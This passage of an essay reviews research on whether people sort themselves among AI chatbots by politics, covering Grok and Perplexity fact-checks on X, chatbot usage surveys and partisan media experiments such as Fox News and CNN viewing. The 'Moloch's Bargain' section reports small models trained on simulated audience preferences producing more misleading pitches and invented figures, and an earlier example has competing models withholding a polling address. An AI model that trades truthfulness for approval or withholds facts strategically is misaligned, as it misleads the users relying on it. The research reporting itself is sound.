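A shared model can serve people badly if providers want some of them to be informed and others not. A follow-up paper by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, gives an example that can be applied to voting. A conservative and a liberal each have to find the right one of ten polling stations. Voting is worth 1 to each of them and staying at home is worth 0.2, so guessing, with a one in ten chance of success, is worse than staying at home.

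One provider gains 1/3 if the conservative votes and 2/3 if the liberal stays at home. The other gains the same amounts with the two voters swapped. If neither model gives the address, both people stay at home and each provider scores 2/3. If either model gives it, both people vote and each provider scores 1/3. So both models withhold it, and each voter gets 0.2 instead of 1. A single provider that wanted everyone to vote, such as an election office, would break this equilibrium.

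Personalization also solves the problem. One provider tells only the conservative where to vote and the other tells only the liberal, so both find their polling station. More generally, Collina and colleagues prove that if a version of the balancing condition holds for each user, competing personalized models serve every user nearly as well as an ideal model that knew only what all the providers know. They also found that some groups are harder to serve. In tests on older models, a mix of models consistently matched the opinions of very conservative Americans less well than those of any other ideological group.

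Even if every user is well served, the public may be misinformed. The theorems guarantee good decisions by each user's own standards, and people can often make such decisions with false beliefs. If two voters would each support their own party whether unemployment was 3% or 7%, believing the wrong figure wouldn't change either vote, so the theorems don't ensure that either voter learns the right one. A single vote also rarely changes a result, so most of the harm from a voter's mistake falls on other people. Personalized models could thus satisfy every user while leaving the two parties' supporters with different beliefs about the facts.

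### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* reports experiments in which rewarding models for popularity usually made them less truthful. The computer scientists Batu El and James Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and writing social media posts about news stories. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and told them to stay faithful to these sources.

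For each source, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, then gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

Training made the models somewhat more popular. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained Qwen 57.5% of the time, and Llama's campaign statements beat the untrained Llama's 54.9% of the time. The table shows the share of texts in which GPT-4o found each of five kinds of misconduct, before and after this training.

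| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported figures in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was in unsupported figures in Qwen's posts, though they remained uncommon. Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer such figures, so a model can gain popularity without inventing numbers. The paper's summary also pairs some results from different runs, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

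"Disinformation" here means numbers that GPT-4o flagged as absent from the source, such as a death toll of 80 where the article reported at least 78. This method misses false claims without numbers, and it counts correct figures that the model drew from elsewhere. Populist language, such as a promise to "take back" the country, isn't necessarily false.

The simulated audience is a more serious limitation, because its members were based largely on film characters. When El and Zou instead described people by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training raised the models' win rates in elections more than it had with the original audience. Unsupported figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, but populist language and misleading sales pitches still did.

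El and Zou used human participants only for the sales task. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This suggests that the gains in persuasiveness were real, but it doesn't show that people would still prefer a pitch after learning it was misleading. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrications.

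The experiment therefore leaves out what keeps providers honest in the theory. Its audience chose the more appealing of two messages, but did not learn whether either was true or suffer from a bad choice. No rival pointed out false claims, because the competing messages came from two versions of the same model.

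## Whether people choose models that agree with them

The first premise of the argument against variety is that people choose models that share their politics. In studies of news, partisans readily pick outlets that share their views when researchers offer them a choice, but most people's everyday news diets are fairly moderate. The evidence on AI looks similar so far. Democrats and Republicans chose different models in an experiment and call on different bots on X, but about nine in ten American chatbot users use ChatGPT.

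### Labelled headlines and everyday news

In *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn showed Americans news headlines with randomly assigned logos from Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC, so the same story could appear under different logos. Republicans and conservatives preferred stories labelled Fox and avoided CNN and NPR. Democrats and liberals avoided Fox and divided their attention about equally between CNN and NPR. The pattern was stronger among people who were more engaged in politics. It also appeared for stories about crime and travel, so people were choosing a brand they trusted even when the story gave them little to agree or disagree with.

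Records of what people actually read show much less sorting. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao examined the browsing histories of 50,000 regular readers of online news for *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016). These readers did most of their reading by going directly to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were usually mainstream. Readers who arrived through social media or search engines were further apart politically, but they also saw more from the side they liked less.

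Andrew Guess similarly found in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021) that most Democrats and Republicans had moderate online news diets, while a small group of partisans made a disproportionate share of the visits to slanted sites. He scored the slant of each person's diet and compared the scores of the two parties. The two distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and by about 50% in 2016, where 100% would mean they were identical.

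Partisan sorting is more common on television than online. In *Quantifying Partisan News Diets in Web and TV Audiences* (2022), Daniel Muise and colleagues analysed billions of browsing and viewing events from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that 17% of Americans were segregated by party through television, compared with about 4% online. Television viewers were also several times more likely than online audiences to keep the same partisan news diet from one month to the next.

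Facebook is another exception. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (2023), by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, used data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Liberals and conservatives saw quite different political news, and the stories they clicked on, shared or commented on differed even more. A substantial group of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false circulated there.

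These results conflict less than they seem to. In an experiment, everybody sees news, including people who would normally skip it, and rival outlets appear side by side. At home, most people open whatever site they are used to, and many rarely read about politics. Iyengar and Hahn measured a preference, whereas the browsing records also reflect habit and convenience.

The answer also depends on whether researchers count people or articles. Suppose 10 people out of 100 read only partisan sites and open 100 articles a month each, while the other 90 open five articles each on mainstream sites. Then 90% of the people read only mainstream sites, but 69% of the articles the group reads are partisan.

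Comparing outlets can also hide sorting, because two readers of the same newspaper can choose entirely different articles. González-Bailón and colleagues found more segregation when they compared individual stories than when they compared outlets. This matters for AI because two people who both use ChatGPT read different responses, each written for their own conversation.

### An experiment with four AI systems

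Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with AI in *Political Identity Drives Choice of Large Language Models* (2026). *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment. In it, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose a model for a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political or general-knowledge answers first.

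Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. If there were only two models, one aligned with each party, the larger gap would mean that about 60% of each party chose its own side's model and 40% chose the other, so the two parties' choices would overlap by 80%.

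Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap, although it should have if they chose models that agreed with them only because agreement is pleasant. The gap probably remained because many participants believed that the model closer to their own views was also more accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of media reputation assumes that readers judge newspapers the same way. The payment result gives less reason to expect that users who want accuracy will all move to the same accurate model.

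Participants made the paid choice later, after they had seen more of the models' answers, and their opinions may have been firmer by then. The result therefore doesn't show that the money widened the gap.

People also tended to return to a model they had previously preferred, doing so in 71% of cases, compared with the 25% that random choice among four models would produce. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates imply a return rate of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. A familiar name therefore helps to keep users, but they returned in most cases even without one. They may have done so out of habit, or because they still thought the model was the best.

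The experiment can't show how much people care about a model's politics, because two explanations fit the same gap. People may care a lot about political differences that they see as small, or care a little about differences that they see as large. Törnberg and colleagues express this with a formula for a choice between two models:

gap between the parties = tanh(α × d)

Here α is how strongly people respond to political fit, and d is half the difference between how far each model seems to be from the user's position. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1, where the parties would be completely sorted. A gap of 19.9 points could come from an α of about 2 and a d of 0.10, or an α of about 4 and a d of 0.05.

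Either way, the formula gives the same prediction for what would happen if models began to seem more different while people cared as much as before.

| Perceived difference between models | Starting from the initial gap | Starting from the gap in the paid task |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 10 points | 20 points |
| Twice as large | 20 points | 38 points |
| Four times as large | 39 points | 67 points |

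These figures are based on the assumption that the two models are equally attractive apart from their politics, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But they suggest that sorting by politics, which is modest today, would become substantial if companies made their models more openly partisan.

### Two bots on X

Political differences also appear when people use AI in public. On X, users can reply to a post and tag Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, to ask whether the post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true" was the most common message users sent to Grok in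 its first six months on X.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. People call on both bots in the same way on X, so convenience should affect their choice less than it does between separate apps. A surplus of Republicans on X can't explain the difference, because it would have made both bots' users more Republican.

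Still, people who publicly ask a bot a question are partly trying to win an argument. A Democrat who wants to embarrass a Republican might tag Grok, expecting the Republican to find its answer harder to dismiss than another bot's. The requests therefore don't show directly which model each person trusts or uses in private.

A bot's ratings did not reliably favour the people who preferred that bot. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies found the same tendency among professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters.

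On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, the two bots agreed 52.6% of the time and contradicted each other 13.6% of the time, with one rating a claim true and the other rating it false. In the remaining third of cases they differed less sharply. For comparison, two bots that each rated 40% of posts true, 40% false and 20% somewhere in between at random would agree 36% of the time and contradict each other 32% of the time. The real bots did considerably better. Even so, if a Republican asked Grok and a Democrat asked Perplexity about the same post, they would get opposite answers about one time in seven.

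Many of these disagreements probably came from ordinary mistakes and borderline claims rather than slant. Renault and colleagues compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's did 57.7% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. The versions of Grok that developers use through xAI's API did better than the bot on X, and their agreement with the humans did not differ significantly from the humans' agreement with each other. Some of the bot's errors therefore seem to come from how X set it up.

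Few of the people who ask Grok on X seem to depend on it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) took a random sample of 169,137 requests from March to May 2025, in which 76.8% of the users appeared only once. This probably overstates how casual the use was, because the sample covers only a small part of the activity, and someone who asked ten times could easily appear in it just once. Renault and colleagues' figures imply some 22 million interactions with the two bots over about seven months. But Bobek and colleagues also found that Grok's replies usually reached few people besides the person who asked.

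That small audience matters because the bots may be replacing Community Notes, which all of a post's readers can see. These are short corrections written by volunteers, and X shows them under a post once enough contributors with differing views rate them helpful. In a study described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project how much people would have contributed to Community Notes without it. In the three months afterwards, people requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than projected. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in proposed notes and suspect that people are using the bots instead, though their data can't show that Grok caused the fall.

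Bobek and colleagues instead see the bots as an addition to Community Notes. Grok usually replied before a note appeared, and its replies did not predict whether a note would follow. Both views could be right, since a post can get both a bot's reply and a note even while volunteers gradually lose interest. But if the notes do decline, separate answers from each party's preferred bot will replace a single correction shown to both parties.

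### Choosing the brand or the answers

In 2025, Republicans on X preferred Grok to other bots, even though its answers were not the most conservative. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that, over the same period, Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer. Republicans most likely preferred Grok because its owner, Elon Musk, is an ally of President Trump and has often attacked other companies' models as "woke".

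Choosing a model by its reputation does less harm than choosing it by its slant, at least while the two differ. Suppose a Republican uses Grok because of Musk and learns from it that a Republican politician's claim is false. He is inclined to trust this source, and he might have ignored the same correction from a model he thought of as liberal. In that case, a model with a conservative reputation could speed up correction, which is the opposite of what the argument against variety predicts.

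The mismatch between Grok's reputation and its answers may not last. By October 2026, Grok 4.7 picked mostly Republicans when Convovo forced it to choose candidates. The new version could still be as strict as the old one about false claims by Republicans, because choosing a candidate and checking a fact are different tasks. But someone who picked Grok for its reputation in 2025 may now get answers from it that fit that reputation better.

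### Distrust without sorting

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, which tested which model people believe separately from which one they choose. Reading fact-checks written by the bots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checkers. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity.

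The researchers picked which model's correction each participant read, so sorting can't explain why the model's name affected whether participants accepted it. This is closer to one of Nguyen's echo chambers than to an epistemic bubble. A Democrat who dismisses whatever Grok writes won't benefit from a second answer from Grok.

The experiment found only a mild echo chamber. The fact-checks improved people's beliefs overall, and one party responding more strongly than the other doesn't mean that the other ignores the correction completely. The distrust also didn't extend to AI fact-checks in general, since Perplexity's name caused no split between the parties even though more Democrats than Republicans ask it for checks. People can therefore divide between two models without coming to distrust the one they don't use.

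The split over Grok may reflect people's opinions of Musk more than their knowledge of the model's answers. If so, an owner's politics can cost a company the trust of half the country, even if its model is accurate. In a market with several such companies, a correction would persuade people mainly when it came from a model that their own side trusted or that neither side saw as political.

### How much room ChatGPT leaves for politics

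The main reason to doubt that people will choose chatbots by party is that they have many other reasons for choosing one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. Among those who used chatbots, 86% used them to search for information, and 63% of those with jobs used them for work. Only 27% used them to get news. Someone who needs help with a spreadsheet has little reason to care which party the model favours, and their employer may already have chosen the model they use at work.

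The survey also asked which chatbots people ever use. The last column below divides each figure by the 49% of adults who said they use chatbots at all.

| Chatbot | Share of US adults | Approximate share of chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 90% |
| Gemini | 24% | 49% |
| Copilot | 17% | 35% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 29% |
| Grok | 8% | 16% |
| Claude | 6% | 12% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 6% |

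So only about 5% of adults use a chatbot but never use ChatGPT. Even if all of them chose a rival for political reasons, they would be far fewer than the 17% of Americans whom Muise and colleagues found to be segregated by party through television. This comparison is rough because someone who uses Grok daily and ChatGPT twice a year counts as a user of both.

The percentages add up to 116, so the average chatbot user has used more than two of these products. That is encouraging for the argument for variety, which depends on people comparing answers. But it doesn't show that users ask more than one chatbot the same political question, and many may use one at work and another on their phone.

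Political questions seem to be concentrated on ChatGPT too. In Evertune's *What AI Models Are Saying to Voters Ahead of the Midterms*, which draws on a commercial panel of more than 150 million conversations, between 70% and 85% of the people who asked about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms did so on ChatGPT. Gemini came second. If people used ChatGPT for work but turned to a model that agreed with them for politics, ChatGPT's share of political questions should have been much lower.

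Few figures show the politics of each model's users, but the available ones show little partisan sorting among the largest chatbots. *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a consumer survey by the market-research firm EMI, found that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. The chatbots ranked in the same order of popularity regardless of party. ChatGPT's users evidently do not see it as a product for Democrats, even though Americans perceive a left lean in most models.

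Differences between the parties can also come from jobs and education. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they compared people in the same occupations and industries. A party gap for a particular model could have a similar cause. In EMI's survey, recent use of Claude rose from 7% in the lowest income bracket to 13% in the highest, so a surplus of Democrats among Claude's users might partly reflect who can afford it or whose employer pays for it. This explanation doesn't work for the experiment by Heseltine and colleagues, in which everyone chose from the same four systems without paying.

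Quality also limits sorting, because a chatbot that is bad at everyday tasks will lose even users who like its politics. *Is the Politicization of Generative AI Inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots, two of them openly political, and found that the new chatbots on conservative social media sites performed unevenly. This obstacle may shrink as good models become cheaper to adapt, because people who have several good enough chatbots to pick from can choose one for its politics without giving up quality.

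Törnberg and colleagues' formula can be extended to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's lead. Suppose that nine in ten people would choose the leading model over a rival if politics played no part, and that politics matters as much as it did in the paid task. The leading model would then be chosen by about 93% of the party that prefers its politics and 86% of the other party. The gap between the parties would shrink from 20 points to about 7.

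But the smaller model's audience would be lopsided. It would attract 14% of one party and 7% of the other, so two-thirds of its users would come from the same party. Similarly, most people read mainstream news sites, while a few slanted sites draw a one-sided audience. Even a small lopsided audience matters, because a company that trains its model on its users' reactions may move the model further towards their views.

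Some small groups of users also have unusual influence. *Americans and AI 2026* covers the general public, but *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports on a survey of people who run political campaigns. In that survey, Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and almost nobody but Republicans used Grok. Iyengar and Hahn likewise found that the most politically engaged people had the strongest preference for news that suited their politics. If campaign staff on each side draft speeches and check claims with different models, those models' errors and emphases could reach voters who never use a chatbot.

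Habit now keeps most people with ChatGPT, so Democrats and Republicans use the same model. If a scandal or a political campaign drove one party to another model, habit would also make that split hard to reverse.

People often encounter AI without choosing a model. In the Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use any chatbot. The search engine's owner chooses the model that writes these summaries. Unless people start choosing search engines by their politics, Democrats and Republicans will get their summaries from the same supplier, though the wording may differ.

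### Different answers from the same product

When one chatbot dominates, people can't sort themselves between models, but the chatbot can still give Democrats and Republicans different answers. When the Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT's memory, the differences were small. On a seven-point scale of slant, answers with memory on differed from answers with memory off by only about 0.1 points more than two memory-off answers differed from each other. The project also found no substantial change in sources or tone. A Democrat and a Republican who both use ChatGPT therefore currently get much more similar information than the audiences of Fox News and NPR do.

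Users could increase this difference themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence stating the user's party changed models' answers far more than memory did. Anyone can save such a sentence in a chatbot's settings. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall proposes that companies offer a menu of ideological lenses. He built a trial version that answers a political question neutrally before the user tries a lens. He argues that people should declare their politics instead of leaving the model to guess, because this would limit sycophancy and make the slant visible.

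People could choose a lens with one click, whereas switching to a model that agrees with them means giving up a familiar product and perhaps a better one. Quality, price and habit now discourage people from choosing a company because its model agrees with them, but would not discourage them from choosing a lens for that reason. On the other hand, Democrats, Republicans and independents in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did not seem to want a sycophantic model that kept them in an echo chamber. Many people might therefore leave the menu on neutral, and those who didn't could see another lens's answer without opening a second chatbot.

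## What a slanted source does to its audience

Sorting does little harm unless congenial sources change what people believe, which is the third premise of the argument against variety. In studies of partisan media, a slanted source readily changes which facts its audience knows but rarely changes their policy views within a few months. Over several years, it can change enough votes to decide a close election. Chatbots can shift opinions in a single conversation, but researchers have not measured what happens to people who rely on one slanted model for months.

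### Fox News and Republican votes

The conservative channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996 and reached towns in different years because it had to negotiate with each cable company. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox on cable by 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in comparable towns without it. Voting in the two groups had followed similar trends in earlier elections, so a local drift to the right probably doesn't explain the result. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox shifted about 200,000 votes nationally, which they think probably decided the very close 2000 election.

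They also estimated what share of its non-Republican viewers Fox convinced to vote Republican. The estimate was 3% to 8% among people who recalled watching Fox in the past week, and 11% to 28% among the much smaller group whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour.

Fox's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. DellaVigna and Kaplan see this as consistent with competition weakening a slanted source, though people with more channels may have just watched less Fox. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover directly, so Fox seems to have changed how people saw the parties, not just one candidate.

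*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox actually had it. With better data, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu then used a different method based on channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, such as 25 instead of 65, and cable companies often gave new channels whatever number was free. Fox's number in an area did not predict how the area had voted before Fox arrived. It also did not predict how much Fox was watched by local satellite subscribers, who had a different, national list of channels. Where Fox's number was lower by one standard deviation, people watched about 2.5 minutes more of it a week, and that extra viewing raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among those it affected. The 2.5 minutes is an average and could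 come from one person in a hundred watching four extra hours a week, which makes an effect on votes more plausible.

The two economists also built a model in which watching Fox makes people more conservative, which in turn makes them watch more Fox. In its simulations, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its slant increased. The later figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The estimate for the liberal channel MSNBC was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an effect on votes.

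PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades* describes a more recent study suggesting that Fox has influenced people's party affiliation and ideology as well as their votes. None of this shows whether viewers became better or worse informed, since either true or false reports can lead a voter to switch parties.

### Fox viewers who watched CNN

To measure what viewers learn, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, which was far more critical of President Trump. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes the 763 participants as overwhelmingly strong conservatives who watched an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. The researchers offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks in September 2020. This group watched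 an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They had to pass quizzes on the programmes to get paid, and answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

Three days after the payments stopped, those who had watched CNN were less likely than the other group to think that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. They were more likely to think that Trump's campaign was neglecting COVID precautions at its rallies. Their views on policing, climate change and race were largely the same as before. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100, but that they saw no effect on how people voted.

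Broockman and Kalla attribute the change in beliefs to "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that each network reports what suits its side and leaves out much of the rest. Fox said almost nothing about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. CNN gave little attention to agreements that Trump's government helped broker between Israel and two Arab states. Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed this kind of slant in their theory of newspapers.

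So the participants largely replaced one selection of facts with another, rather than simply becoming better informed. They learned more facts that favoured the liberal side of stories CNN emphasised, and fewer that favoured the conservative side of stories Fox emphasised. Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader, who follows both sources fully, would have learned more.

The participants also came to doubt Fox, but their opinion of CNN did not change. They were more likely, by 0.20 standard deviations, to disagree that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Trump had spent years attacking CNN's credibility, and these viewers could be expected to be in one of Nguyen's echo chambers, yet they learned from a source they disliked. The published version of the study, summarised in *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, also reports that viewers' attitudes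 became more moderate on the topics that CNN covered.

But two months later, most participants had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had almost completely returned to what they were before. Lempinen reports that Broockman and Kalla think regular viewing keeps "replenishing" partisan beliefs. If they are right, a source's influence lasts about as long as people keep using it.

### Home pages and Facebook subscriptions

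Smaller changes in people's news have smaller effects. In *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) studied 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. They paid some to make Fox News their browser's home page and others to use the left-leaning HuffPost, and encouraged both groups to follow their assigned outlet on social media. According to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), the Fox group spent an extra two minutes a day on Fox's site and the HuffPost group an extra 50 seconds on HuffPost's. Participants had previously spent only about 34 minutes a week on news sites, so the Fox group's online news reading rose by about 40% if they didn't cut back elsewhere.

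Both groups briefly got better at distinguishing recent events from invented ones. Their political opinions and feelings about the parties hardly changed. But both groups came to trust the mainstream media less, and the researchers could still detect this up to a year later. People have to trust a source before they accept its corrections, so this loss of trust could matter more in the long run than the gain in knowledge.

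For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy surveyed 37,494 Facebook users in early 2018 and then offered a random selection of them subscriptions to either four liberal or four conservative news outlets. Subscribing took a few clicks, and about half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. In April or May, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

The offers changed which news sites people visited but had no detectable effect on their answers to 20 questions about issues then in the news. They did change affective polarization, which Levy measured by subtracting each person's rating of the opposing party from their rating of their own, both on a 100-degree thermometer. The gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people offered the other side's outlets than among those offered their own side's. For people who subscribed, the estimate was 0.96 degrees. In another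 experiment, leaving Facebook for a month reduced the gap by about 2 degrees.

Only 17% of the partisan news posts in an ordinary participant's feed came from the other side's outlets. Levy calculates that raising this to 50% would reduce affective polarization by almost 4 degrees. He assumes that the effect keeps growing in proportion to exposure, which the experiment did not test. Reaching 50% would also be hard, because Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from the other side's outlets even when they had subscribed to those outlets.

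### Opposing voices on Twitter

Exposure to the other side can also make people more partisan. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly selected group of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They did not tell this group in advance that the account would pass on 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposing side.

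Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimate rises to 0.60 points for those who correctly answered every quiz question about the messages, but only 53 did. Democrats became slightly more liberal, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero.

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence* notes that Levy's result conflicts with this one. Differences between the two experiments could explain why. Levy's participants chose to subscribe to news outlets, whereas many of the voices on Twitter were politicians and activists whose job is to fight the other party. Bail and colleagues suspect that resentment of elites contributed, though they could not identify the cause. The experiments also measured different things, since Levy found a change in how people felt about the parties and Bail and colleagues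 found one in policy views.

A chatbot's answer to a factual question is more like a news report than a senator's tweet, so I expect backlash to be less common with AI.

 A model that people associate with a hated owner or party could still provoke it, as the split over Grok's name suggests.

### A Facebook feed with less agreement

The largest experiment reduced content from people's own side instead of adding opposing content. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which could not block publication. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed about half of 23,377 consenting users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own side. These posts fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from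 politically mixed sources made up the rest of the difference.

The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarization, views on issues and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Users with the altered feeds saw less from sources that repeatedly post misinformation, but those sources already made up less than 1% of their feeds.

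The change was smaller than it sounds. People with altered feeds saw about 51 fewer posts a day from their own side, but only about 7% of the typical American user's feed was political, so they probably missed just three or four political posts a day. Broockman and Kalla's participants, by contrast, watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

Nyhan and colleagues add that they could not measure effects built up over years of using Facebook. Their result also does not show that adding congenial content would be harmless, since they only reduced it, partly for ethical reasons.

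### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Length | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox viewers watch CNN | 4 weeks | Beliefs about current events, rating of Trump | Vote, views on policing, climate and race |
| Fox or HuffPost as home page | 8 weeks | Knowledge of events, trust in the media | Political opinions |
| News subscriptions on Facebook | About 2 months | Feelings about the parties | Political opinions |
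| Opposing voices on Twitter | 1 month | Republicans' policy views | Democrats' policy views |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | Content of the feed | Feelings, opinions, belief in false claims |

Beliefs about recent events moved most easily, at least when people got a substantial amount of new information. This is probably because few people have a settled view on a campaign's COVID precautions before they hear about them, while most have had one on policing for years. A society needs a common set of facts to argue from, and a slanted source can widen disagreement about facts without making anyone's policy views more extreme. A study that measured only opinions would miss this damage.

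The experiments found no effects on votes, but that doesn't contradict the findings about Fox. Data from thousands of towns can reveal a shift of half a point, but surveys usually can't. Even the Facebook study was designed to detect changes in vote choice of 1.6 points or more, and Broockman and Kalla had only 763 participants. The length of exposure also matters. The CNN viewers' opinions reverted within two months after the payments ended, whereas Fox's effect on voting did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, while the channel was still on the air.

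Most of these studies support the third premise only indirectly, because they didn't give people more of a congenial source. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated how many non-Republicans Fox won over, and most of the experiments exposed people to the other side. The CNN experiment gives the best evidence about congenial news. Viewers' beliefs changed when they watched less Fox and changed back when they returned to it, which suggests that Fox had been maintaining their original beliefs. A congenial source may do harm even without making its audience more extreme, if it keeps them from learning things that would change their minds.

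A source's audience also determines whether its slant widens the gap between groups. When Fox persuades Democrats, it moves the average voter to the right but brings Democrats closer to Republicans. If only Republicans watch, the same slant pushes the two groups apart.

### Hearing both sides at once

Optimists reply that people who hear two slanted sources are protected from both. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested a version of this claim in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). A frame presents an issue in terms of one consideration. For instance, a story about a hate group's planned rally can emphasise free speech or public safety, and readers tend to support the rally more when the story emphasises free speech.

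Chong and Druckman first identified which frames people found strong or weak. They then gave participants different combinations of frames on two issues, the rally and a proposal to limit a city's growth. A strong frame on its own moved opinions considerably. When people read strong frames from both sides, their opinions ended up close to those of people who had read neither. A weak frame did not outweigh a strong one even when it was repeated, and it sometimes pushed people away from the position it supported.

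This supports variety, but only for people who encounter both sides at about the same time. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks. Many participants then sided with whichever message they had read last, because the effect of the first had faded. So someone who asks a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot the same question in one sitting should be fairly well protected against their slant, but someone who asks them a month apart may mostly keep the second answer.

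Two opposed frames leave people roughly where they started. That is a good result if the question is how to weigh free speech against safety. But if a reader began with the wrong figure for the unemployment rate, two slanted arguments that cancel each other out won't correct it.

### Fact-checks from left-wing and right-wing bots

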